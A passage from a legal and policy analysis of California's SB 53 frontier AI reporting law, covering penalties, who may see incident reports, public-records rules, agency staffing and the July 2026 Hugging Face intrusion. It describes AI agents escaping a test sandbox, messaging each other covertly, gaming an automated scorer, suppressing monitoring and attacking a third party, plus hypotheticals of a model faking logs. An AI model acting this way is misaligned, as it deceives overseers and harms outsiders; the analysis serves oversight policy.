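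The maximum penalty for one violation, one million dollars, is modest for large developers, at most 0.2 percent of their yearly revenue. A company that hid an incident could face a higher total, because it might have failed to report, made a misleading statement and broken the incident-response part of its framework, which would be three violations. It is not clear whether each day of delay counts as a separate violation.

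The Attorney General can also sue under other laws. Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion, and the caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and nuisance law. The suit seeks $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). That is a small fraction of SB 53's maximum penalty, but the total could exceed it if a court found enough violations.

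### Three invented incidents

If intruders copied the weights of an unreleased frontier model from a company's servers and nobody got hurt, SB 53 would not require the company to report the theft. The clause on weights does not apply without an injury. SB 53 counts intangible property, but even if the weights were worth more than $1 billion, the clause on catastrophic harm would not apply because it requires the model to do something on the law's list, and here people did the stealing. The company's next internal-use risk summary would not have to mention the theft either, since the risk comes from storing the model and not from using it.

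If the thieves use the model a year later in an attack that injures someone, the theft becomes reportable, and the company has 15 days from discovering this to report it. It may never connect the two events. An employee who works on the risk of such thefts could go to the Attorney General before any attack if he reasonably believed that the stolen model posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. He might well have good grounds if the model could help make biological weapons. The employee would then be the state's best chance of an early warning.

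In the second case, a company is using an unreleased model to write software for its engineers. The model finds that a monitoring program is slowing its work, turns the program off and sends its supervisors fake logs showing it still running. An engineer finds out a week later. The work was not designed as a test, and the fake logs are plainly a deceptive technique that defeats monitoring. Whether the company must report depends on whether the episode demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. One engineer might argue that a model that disables its monitoring for convenience could do the same when the stakes are higher. Another might point out that it was only trying to finish a job faster and did nothing dangerous while unobserved. The text allows either conclusion, and the company has an obvious interest in the second. If the model had turned the program off without faking logs,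 the argument for reporting would be weaker still, although the developer would have been just as unable to monitor it.

According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint noted that OpenAI had reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That disclosure was public, but outsiders cannot use a records request to find out whether OpenAI also filed an incident report.

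Finally, suppose a model breaks out of the environment where its developer is testing its hacking skills. With no human directing it, it attacks a shipping company and causes $400 million in damage. Because no one is hurt, the clauses on weights and loss of control do not apply. An autonomous cyberattack is on the list of dangerous conduct, but the damage is well short of $1 billion. On the literal reading, then, the clause on catastrophic harm does not apply either. On the looser reading it might, if the developer could have foreseen that such an attack would cause more than $1 billion in damage.

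The developer could even dispute the size of the loss. SB 53 counts damage to or loss of property, which may not include the income a shipping company loses while its systems are down. If the model had attacked 300 companies and cost each $4 million, the total would be $1.2 billion, but the developer could argue that these were 300 separate incidents.

The developer might still have to report the attack under the deception clause if the model had hidden its escape from the staff monitoring it. The exclusion would not apply, because the test was of hacking, not deception, and $400 million in damage would be strong evidence of increased risk. If the model had made the same attack in full view of its monitors, the developer would have no clear duty to report it. The closest real case is the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, which the state said did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho,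 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

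## The law as signed: who may see the reports

Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers file. Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows Cal OES or the Attorney General to send incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". They do not have to share any reports, but if they do, they must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity.

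The list omits most of those who assess AI risk professionally, including foreign governments, international bodies and independent evaluators. It also omits other AI developers, although the California Report had suggested that agencies might share anonymized findings with them.

Internal-use risk summaries fall under a stricter rule, which requires Cal OES to take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to personnel with a specific need to know the information. The clause on passing reports to others does not mention these summaries, and the annual incident report does not cover them.

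| Possible reader | Critical safety incident report | Employee report | Internal-use risk summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Receives it | May receive it as a state agency | Receives it, but only for staff with a need to know |
| Attorney General | Implied, since the Attorney General may pass it on | Receives it | Not named |
| Legislature and Governor | May receive it | May receive it | Not named |
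| Federal government | May receive it | May receive it, from the state or from the employee | Not named |
| Other appropriate state agencies | May receive it | May receive it | Not named |
| Foreign governments and international bodies | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Researchers and the public | Anonymized information in Cal OES's annual report | Anonymized information in the Attorney General's annual report | Nothing |

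CalMatters reported that incident reports would go to legislators and Newsom, not to people who file records requests. But SB 53 permits Cal OES to share the reports without requiring it to, so legislators may never see a given report.

The need-to-know rule is unclear because the Legislature did not specify whose personnel it covers. Cal OES runs its cybersecurity center with three other state bodies, and their staff might qualify. The Attorney General's lawyers would surely need to read a summary before suing a company for sending an inadequate one. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), the staff analysis for the Assembly's floor vote, describes the summaries as confidential and does not discuss either case.

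The rule also applies to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models". The better reading is that it concerns only the summaries, since it appears in the subdivision about them and the Legislature expressly allowed Cal OES to pass on incident reports. A cautious agency might still apply it to both, because the phrase could literally include an incident report about a model that only the company's own staff were using. Cal OES could then refuse to send that report even to the Legislature.

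The Attorney General's annual report on employee reports must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. But before passing on an individual report, officials are not required to consider the risk of revealing the employee's identity. This looks like an oversight, because someone on a small safety team may be easy to recognise from what they report.

### How the Public Records Act works

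The Public Records Act dates from 1968 and is modelled on the federal Freedom of Information Act. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 473* (2021) reorganized and renumbered it, with no intended change in substance. The Act covers any writing about public business that a state or local agency prepares, owns, uses or retains, including emails and recordings. Any person or company may ask for a record, including researchers outside the United States, and the agency may not restrict access because of the purpose of the request.

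A 2012 Court of Appeal decision, which Justia reproduces, describes the procedure for public records requests. The agency normally has 10 days to decide whether to hand over copies, and can take 14 more in unusual circumstances. If it refuses, it must explain why, and the requester can sue. A requester who wins recovers legal costs, and one who loses pays the agency's costs only if the case was clearly frivolous.

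Agencies can refuse requests for records that fall under an exemption. The First Amendment Coalition's *CRPA Primer Sept 2023 update* (2023) counts several hundred exemptions in other statutes, beyond those in the Act itself. Many of these protect information that private parties had to give the government. To use the Act's general exemption, an agency must show that, on the facts of the case, the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

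Cal OES does not have to meet that test under SB 53. The law specifically exempts incident reports, employee reports and internal-use risk summaries, so the agency need only show that the document is one of these. Ordinarily it would have to remove the sensitive passages and release the rest, as the California Attorney General's Office's *Summary Public Records Act* explains. But SB 53 exempts the whole report, so Cal OES need not release any of it. A researcher who requests an incident report should expect a lawful refusal even if the incident is years old and the danger has passed.

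In 2004, California voters added a right of access to official records to the state constitution and preserved existing exemptions. This right required the Legislature to justify SB 53's exemption, which it did in a one-sentence finding based on public safety and the response to incidents. The finding does not mention trade secrets or the possibility that companies would be more candid in private. Courts must read restrictions on access narrowly, so in a doubtful case a judge would probably ask whether secrecy served public safety.

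The exemption covers the reports themselves but not everything Cal OES writes about them, so it could easily be unclear whether a related record is exempt. A researcher could ask for a log showing how many reports had arrived, the agency's rules on who has a need to know, or a letter in which a company proposed to send its summaries once a year. Cal OES might invoke the general exemption, but it would then have to justify secrecy on the facts, and it would struggle to explain how publishing the number of reports could endanger anyone. These requests may be the most promising use of the Act for outside assessors, though they would produce information about the reporting system rather than the models.

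SB 53's exemption also covers only incident reports "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services". If a company warned a police department within 24 hours, as the law requires when lives are in imminent danger, the exemption would not cover that warning. To withhold it, the police would probably rely on the separate exemption for investigation records.

### Could Cal OES publish a report voluntarily?

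An exemption normally allows an agency to withhold a record but does not require it to. The California Supreme Court took this view in *CBS, Inc. v. Block* (1986, reproduced by Cetient), a case about concealed-weapon licences. It held that an agency may override an exemption when "a dominating public interest favors disclosure". Agencies do not have this discretion where another law prohibits release.

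Under the California Emergency Services Act, certain cybersecurity reports about state agencies "shall not be disclosed pursuant to any state law", according to Counsel Stack's *California § 8592.45*. The Legislature therefore had a model for a firm ban, but in SB 53 it wrote only that incident reports "are exempt" from the Public Records Act. The difference suggests that Cal OES could choose to publish an incident report. It could even adopt a policy of publishing reports once an incident was over, because the Public Records Act lets agencies give the public more access than the minimum.

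There are two good arguments against Cal OES having discretion to share incident reports more widely. The Legislature had little reason to list four permitted recipients if the agency could give the reports to everyone. An anonymized annual report would also be rather pointless if the agency could publish the originals with the companies' names. The wording still seems to favour discretion, particularly for an old incident whose lessons other developers need, but this is arguable.

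A company could also go to court to stop publication. In the 2012 case, a teacher named Marken sued to stop his school district from releasing an investigation report about his conduct. The Court of Appeal decided that people in his position can bring such suits, though it admitted the question was "not free from doubt". A developer would have to show that some other law prohibited the release, and would most likely rely on trade-secret law. Cal OES might prefer to avoid such a lawsuit.

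The agency almost certainly cannot publish internal-use risk summaries, because the Legislature told it to limit access to people with a need to know.

### Why Cal OES cannot easily share with one researcher

Most researchers would be content to read a report in confidence, as independent evaluators sometimes read companies' internal documents. But the Public Records Act makes it difficult for an agency to share reports this way.

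The difficulty goes back to *Black Panther Party v. Kehoe* (1974), a California Court of Appeal case about letters in which members of the public complained to the state about collection agencies. The Black Panther Party and a group representing older people asked to see the letters. The court agreed that they were exempt from disclosure but ordered the state to release them because officials had been giving copies to the collection agencies. It held that records must be "completely public or completely confidential", and that officials may not choose who receives them.

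The Legislature turned this rule into a statute in 1981. Under the current version, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 7921.505*, an agency that discloses an exempt record to a member of the public waives the exemption. The waiver applies to the exemptions listed in the statute and to "other similar provisions of law", which probably include SB 53's exemption even though it is in a different code. If Cal OES gave an incident report to a scientist at Stanford, it would probably have to give the same report to a journalist, a rival company or a hacker who asked for it.

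The California Supreme Court held in *Ardon v. City of Los Angeles* (2016) that only a voluntary and knowing disclosure waives an exemption, so leaks and mistakes do not. In that case, the city had accidentally included privileged documents in records it gave to a lawyer. The court also confirmed that agencies may not selectively disclose exempt records to one member of the public and refuse others.

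The rule may cause trouble for Cal OES when a member of the public reports an incident. The agency might naturally send the report to the developer and ask for a response, much as officials did in the debt-collection case, but a company counts as a member of the public for this purpose. Some financial and health regulators have an exception that lets them show records to the businesses they oversee, but Cal OES is not among them. It would be safer to question the developer without handing over the report.

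The exception that matters most to outside assessors lets an agency give an exempt record to another governmental agency without waiving the exemption, if the recipient agrees to keep it confidential. Only people whom the head of the receiving agency has authorized in writing may see the record, and they may use it only for purposes consistent with existing law. A researcher therefore has a better chance of reading a report by working for a government body than by asking as a private person.

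### Routes to an outside assessor

A research agreement with Cal OES might let outside researchers see the reports. FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code* defines "member of the public" to exclude employees and agents of a federal, state or local agency when they act in that role. If Cal OES hired an academic to help review incident reports, showing her the files should not waive the exemption. The agency has a practical reason to hire such people, because it has to review every report developers file and its usual work is disaster response.

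An academic could arguably see incident reports through Cal OES, but only if she really worked for the agency. Giving her data under a contract for her own study would probably count as disclosure to a member of the public. Working for the agency would also limit her independence, since she could publish only what it approved. To see the summaries, she would need to qualify as personnel with a specific need to know. An expert the agency hired to interpret them might qualify, but someone writing a general survey of AI risk would not.

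The University of California might be able to receive reports as a state body. The Public Records Act's definition of a state agency is broad enough to include it and excludes only bodies that belong to the Legislature or the courts. The judges in Marken's case also cited a 1978 decision in a dispute with the university's Regents. If the university is a state agency, Cal OES could send an incident report to a research centre at Berkeley under a confidentiality agreement without making it public.

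It is less clear whether the university is an "appropriate" state agency under SB 53. The Legislature did not define the word, and Davis Wright Tremaine put it in quotation marks when summarizing the clause. Cal OES could reasonably consider a group that studies how models deceive their developers more appropriate than most state departments. But SB 53 names the university in its plans for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and gives it no role in handling reports, which may mean legislators did not intend professors to read them.

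Even if the argument succeeded, a professor who quoted a report in a paper might waive that report's exemption, since the waiver rule also applies to agencies' employees. She could more safely publish conclusions drawn from many reports. Researchers at private universities such as Stanford could not use this route.

SB 53 names the federal government, so Cal OES can send an incident report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation without deciding whether the center is "appropriate". Federal employees acting in their official role are not members of the public, so sending them the report would not waive the exemption. But nobody outside the government has a right to make Cal OES send it, and the list does not include the summaries.

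SB 53 does not limit what federal officials may do with a report once they have it. They could discuss it with a foreign counterpart or an outside adviser unless federal law or a condition set by California prevented them. Researchers could also request it from the federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act, though this route is arguable at best. SB 53's exemption would not apply directly, because it covers only the California Act, but the federal Act has its own exemptions, and the developer could sue to block the release.

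Foreign institutes have a weaker claim than any of these bodies. The Public Records Act's references to federal, state and local agencies presumably cover only American ones, so a scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute would count as a member of the public. The exception for confidential sharing uses the broader phrase "a governmental agency", which might include a foreign one. But SB 53's list of recipients does not include foreign agencies, and the International AI Safety Report is not written by a government. In both cases, the best chance of reading an incident report through official channels is probably through a federal agency willing to share it.

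SB 53 exempts incident reports only from the Public Records Act, which does not apply to the Legislature. A separate law governs access to the Legislature's records, so a researcher could argue that a report loses its protection once Cal OES sends the Legislature a copy. The argument is weak, because legislators are unlikely to have protected a report at Cal OES while meaning to expose it in their own files. An exception in the Legislature's own records law might also cover the report. The Governor's office is subject to the Public Records Act, so its copy would remain exempt.

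Legislators could do more for researchers by discussing the reports publicly. SB 53 does not require recipients of incident reports to keep them confidential, although Cal OES could set conditions before sending one. A senator who had read several could question a company about them at a public hearing. Researchers would hear only what the senator chose to raise, but they might learn which kinds of failure were recurring long before anyone published the reports.

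Incident reports might also come out through lawsuits. The Public Records Act does not affect the right of people in a lawsuit to demand evidence from each other, and an agency that hands over a record in legal proceedings does not waive its exemption. Someone suing over an injury caused by a model could therefore ask the developer for its incident report. A judge might order the company to produce it, but only under seal.

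Developers have much more freedom than the state to share these documents. SB 53 does not stop a developer from publishing its own incident report or showing an internal-use risk summary to an evaluator such as METR. The rule against choosing recipients applies only to agencies, so a developer can show a document to one researcher and refuse another. Developers will presumably be more willing to share documents that make them look careful.

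An employee who gave a researcher a copy of an incident report would take a serious risk, because SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover disclosures to researchers or journalists.

### When reports go to Washington instead

SB 53 also lets a developer follow federal reporting rules that Cal OES has designated by regulation as a substitute for California's, so some incident reports may never reach the state. The federal rules must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer that chooses them complies with SB 53 to the extent that it follows them.

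If Cal OES's annual report showed fewer incidents after such a change, that might only be because several companies had switched to the federal rules. To interpret the figures, outsiders would need to know which companies had switched. The companies' declarations to Cal OES are not incident reports, so SB 53's exemption does not seem to cover them, and outsiders might be able to get them through a records request.

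The substitute would not replace the internal-use risk summaries, because it applies only to duties in the section on incident reporting, and the duty to send summaries is in the section before it. California could therefore continue to receive companies' assessments of the risks from their internal models while a federal agency received the incident reports.

A developer that opted for the federal rules and then broke them would also violate SB 53, so even voluntary federal guidance becomes binding on a company that chooses it. The Attorney General could seek the usual penalty from a large developer. But if the state did not receive the other reports, it might have no way to notice a missing one and would depend on the federal agency to tell it. Cal OES must stop accepting the federal rules as a substitute if they no longer meet the conditions, for example because a new administration weakens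 them. A company can also return to reporting to California.

Two other provisions could keep reports from the state without any decision by Cal OES. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could end the reporting duty. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. For example, a company might run a special version of its model for a military agency under a contract that forbids it to discuss failures with anyone else. The company could then argue that it had no duty to tell Cal OES about an incident involving that version.

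## January to July 2026: the reporting portal opens

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and required Cal OES to set up one system for incident reports and another for internal-use risk summaries. Cal OES put both behind a single link on the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The page was online by May, but it does not list a launch date for the portal.

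### What the portal accepts

Members of the public and frontier developers can both use the portal to report incidents. Only large frontier developers must submit summaries to the state, although Cal OES lists the two kinds of document together, as though anyone could file either.

The Cal OES portal page doesn't explain what counts as a critical safety incident or mention the 15-day deadline. It links to the full text of the law and quotes only the duty to send summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Someone who had seen a chatbot do something alarming would have to read the statute to find out whether it counted as an incident, and most people won't. The portal will probably receive some public reports of events far outside the definition and miss others because people gave up.

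Cal OES also repeats the Legislature's finding that reporting must be "mandatory, standardized, and objective". SB 53 does little to standardize the summaries, since it sets no minimum content. They will be comparable only if Cal OES asks all companies the same questions when they file.

Cal OES invites people to submit both kinds of document "confidentially". In the section of SB 53 that Counsel Stack reproduces, that word applies only to the system for receiving the summaries. The official digest of the signed law, in a copy posted by the law firm Sidley, draws the same distinction. Even if a developer submits an incident report through the portal "confidentially", Cal OES may still pass it to other parts of government.

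The promise could also discourage publication. Cal OES probably has discretion to release an incident report once the danger is over, but a company that filed one after reading "confidentially" on the state's website could fairly complain if the agency did.

Outside researchers can't see what companies have reported, but they can comment on who should have to report through the California Department of Technology, which must advise the Legislature on the law's definitions. Individuals can use the department's online form to give their views on what should count as a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, and to add other comments. The department also runs information sessions on how to take part. It asks people to leave out confidential or proprietary information, and it directs anyone with an incident or a summary to submit to the cybersecurity center.

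### Two posts and $618,000

The law's effect depends heavily on the agencies that carry it out and the resources they get, as Rishi Bommasani told CalMatters shortly before it took effect. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) includes the Assembly Appropriations Committee's estimate that the work might cost Cal OES in the low millions of dollars a year, depending mostly on how many people it needed. That work included receiving the summaries, reviewing incident reports, writing the annual report and, "if warranted", adopting regulations.

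Newsom's budget proposal was smaller, with two positions and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to implement SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The agency would have 1,914 positions in all. The same list of requests included three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations.

The proposal describes the money as funding for the two reporting systems. It doesn't mention reviewing the reports or writing the annual report, though the same two people would presumably do both. The money was for the fiscal year that began on 1 July 2026, so Cal OES would have had to launch and run the portal for the law's first six months with staff and funds it already had.

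Newsom proposed more for the state Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs, with eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year after that. The Appropriations Committee had guessed that enforcement staff might cost "low hundreds of thousands of dollars at a minimum". The larger sum is understandable because the Attorney General has to bring any lawsuits and write a separate annual report on what employees disclose. But the Attorney General can only sue over a bad incident report or a thin summary if somebody notices the problem, and that job falls first to the two people at Cal OES.

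Staff of the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee noticed that the Cal OES request didn't match the earlier estimates. The administration said late amendments to the bill had kept the agency's costs out of the analysis, but the September 2025 floor analysis does include an estimate for Cal OES. The administration may have meant an earlier analysis, from when the Attorney General was still to receive the reports. In March 2026 the staff recommended leaving both requests open for a later decision, and neither was listed for discussion at that day's hearing.

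If Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all count as large frontier developers and all follow the standard schedule, Cal OES should have received about ten summaries by the end of July. Two people may be enough to read them, but judging them is much harder, because a reader would need to know enough about AI to see what a company had left out and have time to ask the company about it.

Cal OES has hired at least one person with that kind of background. Michael Chen worked on the Carnegie report on implementing SB 53 while at the University of Oxford, and had moved to Cal OES by the time it came out in November 2026. Ziosi gives his new employer but not his job there. The state competes with AI companies for such people. According to the same list of contributors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead the group that advised Newsom, had gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of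 the report's advisers, had gone to OpenAI.

### Procedures still in draft

Jonathan Snow, the Cal OES deputy director whose division includes the cybersecurity center, told legislators on 10 August 2026 that the portal was running. He said the center was still writing standard procedures for deciding how to respond to a report and which agencies to involve. After that summer's security incidents, it had briefed frontier developers on their duties under SB 53, and it planned more briefings (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026, hearing transcript).

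The law had then been in force for seven months. If a company had reported in February that a model had deceived its developer, Cal OES would have had to improvise its response. Three months after Snow's testimony, the Carnegie report still described how to triage incident information as one of the design choices facing California. Triage matters to outside assessors because it will shape the records behind the annual report. An agency that sorts incidents by how urgently it must respond may not record what a scientist would want, such as how long a model had been misbehaving before anyone noticed.

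Snow also told legislators that the summaries would help the center identify "risk patterns which threat actors may seek to exploit". That focus, natural for a cybersecurity center, fits only part of what the summaries cover. Much of the risk from internal use comes from the model itself, which might get around its developer's controls with no criminal or foreign spy involved. An analyst looking for weaknesses that hackers could use might pay less attention to a company's doubts about whether its monitoring still worked.

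The companies that file reports also help California defend its computer networks. Kyla Guru, a cyber threats policy manager at Anthropic, told the same hearing that California was one of the first two states to join the company's programme of credits and training for state and local governments, which launched in June. She said the state's security operations center had found 40 vulnerabilities using Anthropic's standard models. John Lindsay of OpenAI said his company had offered officials in several states, including California, up to $1 million in free use of its models for authorised security testing. Snow said the two companies offered a "unique capability" for responding to cyber threats.

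None of this is improper, and regular contact may let Cal OES hear about problems that companies don't have to report. It could also make officials slower to accuse a partner of sending an inadequate summary. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which effect is stronger while the summaries are secret.

### How companies find incidents

A large developer's published framework must explain how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages the risk from its internal use of models. The framework doesn't have to state when the company sends its summaries to Cal OES, or whether it has sent any.

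Companies were not reporting much on their own before SB 53. Bommasani belongs to a Stanford group that scores AI companies on transparency, and CalMatters reported that only three of the 13 companies the group had recently studied regularly reported incidents. The average transparency score had also fallen over the previous year. The sample may include companies too small for SB 53 to cover, but the finding is a reason to doubt that every developer already had a system for noticing incidents when the law took effect.

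In its 2025 letter supporting the bill, Anthropic had claimed that companies already did what SB 53 required. It cited its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it evaluates and limits risks as its models improve, and its system cards, which describe each model's abilities and limits. It credited Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft with similar practices and did not mention Meta or xAI. These examples support the claim for the documents the law requires companies to publish. They are much weaker evidence for the confidential summaries, which cover models used inside the company whether or not they are released, because a system card normally accompanies a release. Anthropic cited no existing practice for that part of the law.

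Guru's testimony gives the clearest evidence of how a company finds incidents. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test logs for similar incidents. It found three cases in which an Anthropic model got into a real organisation's systems through an internet connection that the test environment should not have had. Guru said Anthropic stopped the testing, told the organisations and brought in an outside group to review what had happened.

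Anthropic deserves credit for searching its logs and publishing what it found. But it had held the logs all along and searched them because a competitor had disclosed its own failure. The 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so a company that never searches its logs may never have anything to report. The law's ban on misleading statements wouldn't help much either, since the company would honestly believe that nothing had happened.

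A confidential report from OpenAI to Cal OES could hardly have had the same effect on Anthropic. Anthropic would have had to wait months for an anonymized annual report, which would have given it less detail to search for. This is a strong reason to publish at least a general description of each kind of failure soon after it happens.

### Whether the summaries contain more than companies publish

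Companies already publish a good deal about what their models can do. Guru pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had published its own evaluation of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to the public in June with added safeguards. She also described a September 2025 case in which Anthropic caught a Chinese state-sponsored group using its model to spy on about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic shut the operation down, notified the victims and published an account for other defenders.

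The evaluation measured a model's abilities and the espionage case involved a customer, so neither publication was about internal use. A researcher who read both would still not know how many of Anthropic's own engineers let a model work unsupervised, or what the company thought could go wrong if the model acted against its instructions.

A summary for Cal OES could answer such questions, and it should arrive whether or not the company has a launch to announce. The company does not need to remove trade secrets from the summary, because so few officials are allowed to read it.

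But companies have reasons to keep their summaries short. They can be fined for misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so their lawyers will prefer careful, general sentences to frank estimates. They also face little outside pressure to be thorough, since a summary may have only two readers, who also have other work.

If a company publishes its own account of the risks from internal use, the summary will probably contain much the same analysis, with more recent dates and perhaps some unreleased models, and might even be a condensed version of that account. When a company publishes nothing on the subject, the summary may be the only account outside the company, however thin, so outside assessors lose the most from secrecy where companies voluntarily disclose the least. California could test this by comparing each company's summary with its public account and publishing a sentence or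 two on how far they differ, but SB 53 does not require it to.

At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, said that the companies' voluntary accounts of that summer's incidents would probably help more than anything the state received under SB 53.

### No public count

Cal OES has not published a count of the incident reports or summaries it has received. Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any reports had come into the portal. Without giving a number, he replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the recent incidents and sharing information with them, and that OpenAI's case hadn't met the law's threshold. On the summaries, he said in his opening statement only that Cal OES "can receive" them.

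His answer could mean that there were no reports, or that there were a few he didn't want to discuss in public. Bauer-Kahan had already told the companies' witnesses that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, which would make an empty portal less surprising. Her claim about the thresholds is doubtful, given what Singer and Phillips-Robins reported about OpenAI and xAI soon afterwards. A lack of incident reports could mean that nothing met the narrow definition, but large developers owe summaries even when nothing has gone wrong, so a lack of those would be harder to excuse.

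Cal OES could release the numbers at any time, with or without a records request. Its *Reports to the Legislature* web page lists documents for 2025 but none yet for 2026. One of the 2025 documents is the cybersecurity center's report on its spending and activities in the fiscal year that ended in June 2024, so the public waited at least six months for it.

Legislators could get the numbers sooner by asking again. Assemblymember Jeff Gonzalez complained at the hearing that the Legislature was learning of incidents only after they had happened, and the chair, Jacqui Irwin, advised him to have Cal OES brief him at his office. The agency is allowed to show legislators the incident reports, so it would have little reason to refuse them a total. If it asks for more staff, the budget committees could also require it to say how many documents its current staff have handled.

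Large developers could answer part of the question themselves, because each is free to tell the public whether it has sent its summaries and on what schedule.

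## July and August 2026: the Hugging Face intrusion falls outside the law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own. Nobody had told these agents to attack another company. SB 53 had been in force for six months, and this was the first well-known event to test its reporting rules. Cal OES concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report it. Outsiders still learned a great deal about the intrusion in less than seven weeks, from the two companies and from researchers OpenAI gave access to.

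### How the agents got out, and when

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no internet access. The agents could still download software packages through a service on OpenAI's own network. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, agents exploited flaws in this service to reach the internet, where they found Hugging Face users' exposed login credentials. They used those credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own software to run commands on dozens of its servers and copy four private code repositories.

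A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, also took part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so both probably count as frontier models under SB 53.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave each other messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the trouble came from agents stuck on tasks that had no solution, which looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly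 sought clues to how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had at first described them as hunting for the test's answers.

Some accounts misdate the intrusion. The background paper for legislators, California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), puts the test in late July, and so does The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

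- 8 July: agents reach the internet.
- 11 to 13 July: agents break into Hugging Face's production systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the intrusion.
- 19 July: a security alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity on its own network.
- 20 July: OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face and tells the company.
- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before July. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the download service. They shut the service down, closed the flaws they knew of, and resumed the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs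 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings.

SB 53 requires a report within 15 days of discovery. If the attack on Hugging Face was reportable, and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, a report was due by 4 August. It would be much harder to establish what OpenAI's staff had already discovered in May or June, because the people who saw the early signs did not handle the July response.

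### The hearing of 10 August

The Assembly's cybersecurity and privacy committees held a joint hearing at the State Capitol on 10 August, scheduled before the news broke. John Lindsay told legislators that OpenAI's trouble came from three unusual conditions occurring together: the agents' improvised way of passing messages, a highly persistent research model, and hacking tests with reduced safeguards.

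Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said SB 53 left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack. She took the law to cover a loss of control only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure 50 people or cause a billion dollars in damage. Her reading is stricter than the text, under which one injury is enough, but the difference doesn't matter here. According to the transcript CalMatters published, Lindsay would not give a "categorical legal or policy classification" of the event while OpenAI was still investigating. He said loss of control had both technical and legal meanings, and that the classification depended on factors such as whether the model was still pursuing its assigned objective and whether people could have contained it.

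Jonathan Snow of Cal OES was less guarded. Brandon Pho's article for Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quotes him as saying that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, but gives no reasoning. A spokesperson for the agency told Pho that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but unlike most such incidents, this one involved the company's own models attacking another company.

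The word "threshold" suggests that Cal OES was considering how much harm the agents had done. Legislators had reason to do the same, because their background paper lists only incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the reporting duty in much the same terms. Neither mentions the clause on deception of the developer, which requires no harm and is the most likely to cover what happened.

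### Whether the law covered it

The clause on model weights does not apply. OpenAI's reports describe no theft of weights, and nobody was injured.

The loss-of-control clause also does not apply, because no one was injured, although OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense. They left the sandbox, spent days attacking a third party, and were still active on OpenAI's own network when the company noticed. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. The September 2025 amendments removed property damage from this clause. Under the earlier wording, the need to rebuild another company's compromised servers might well have qualified.

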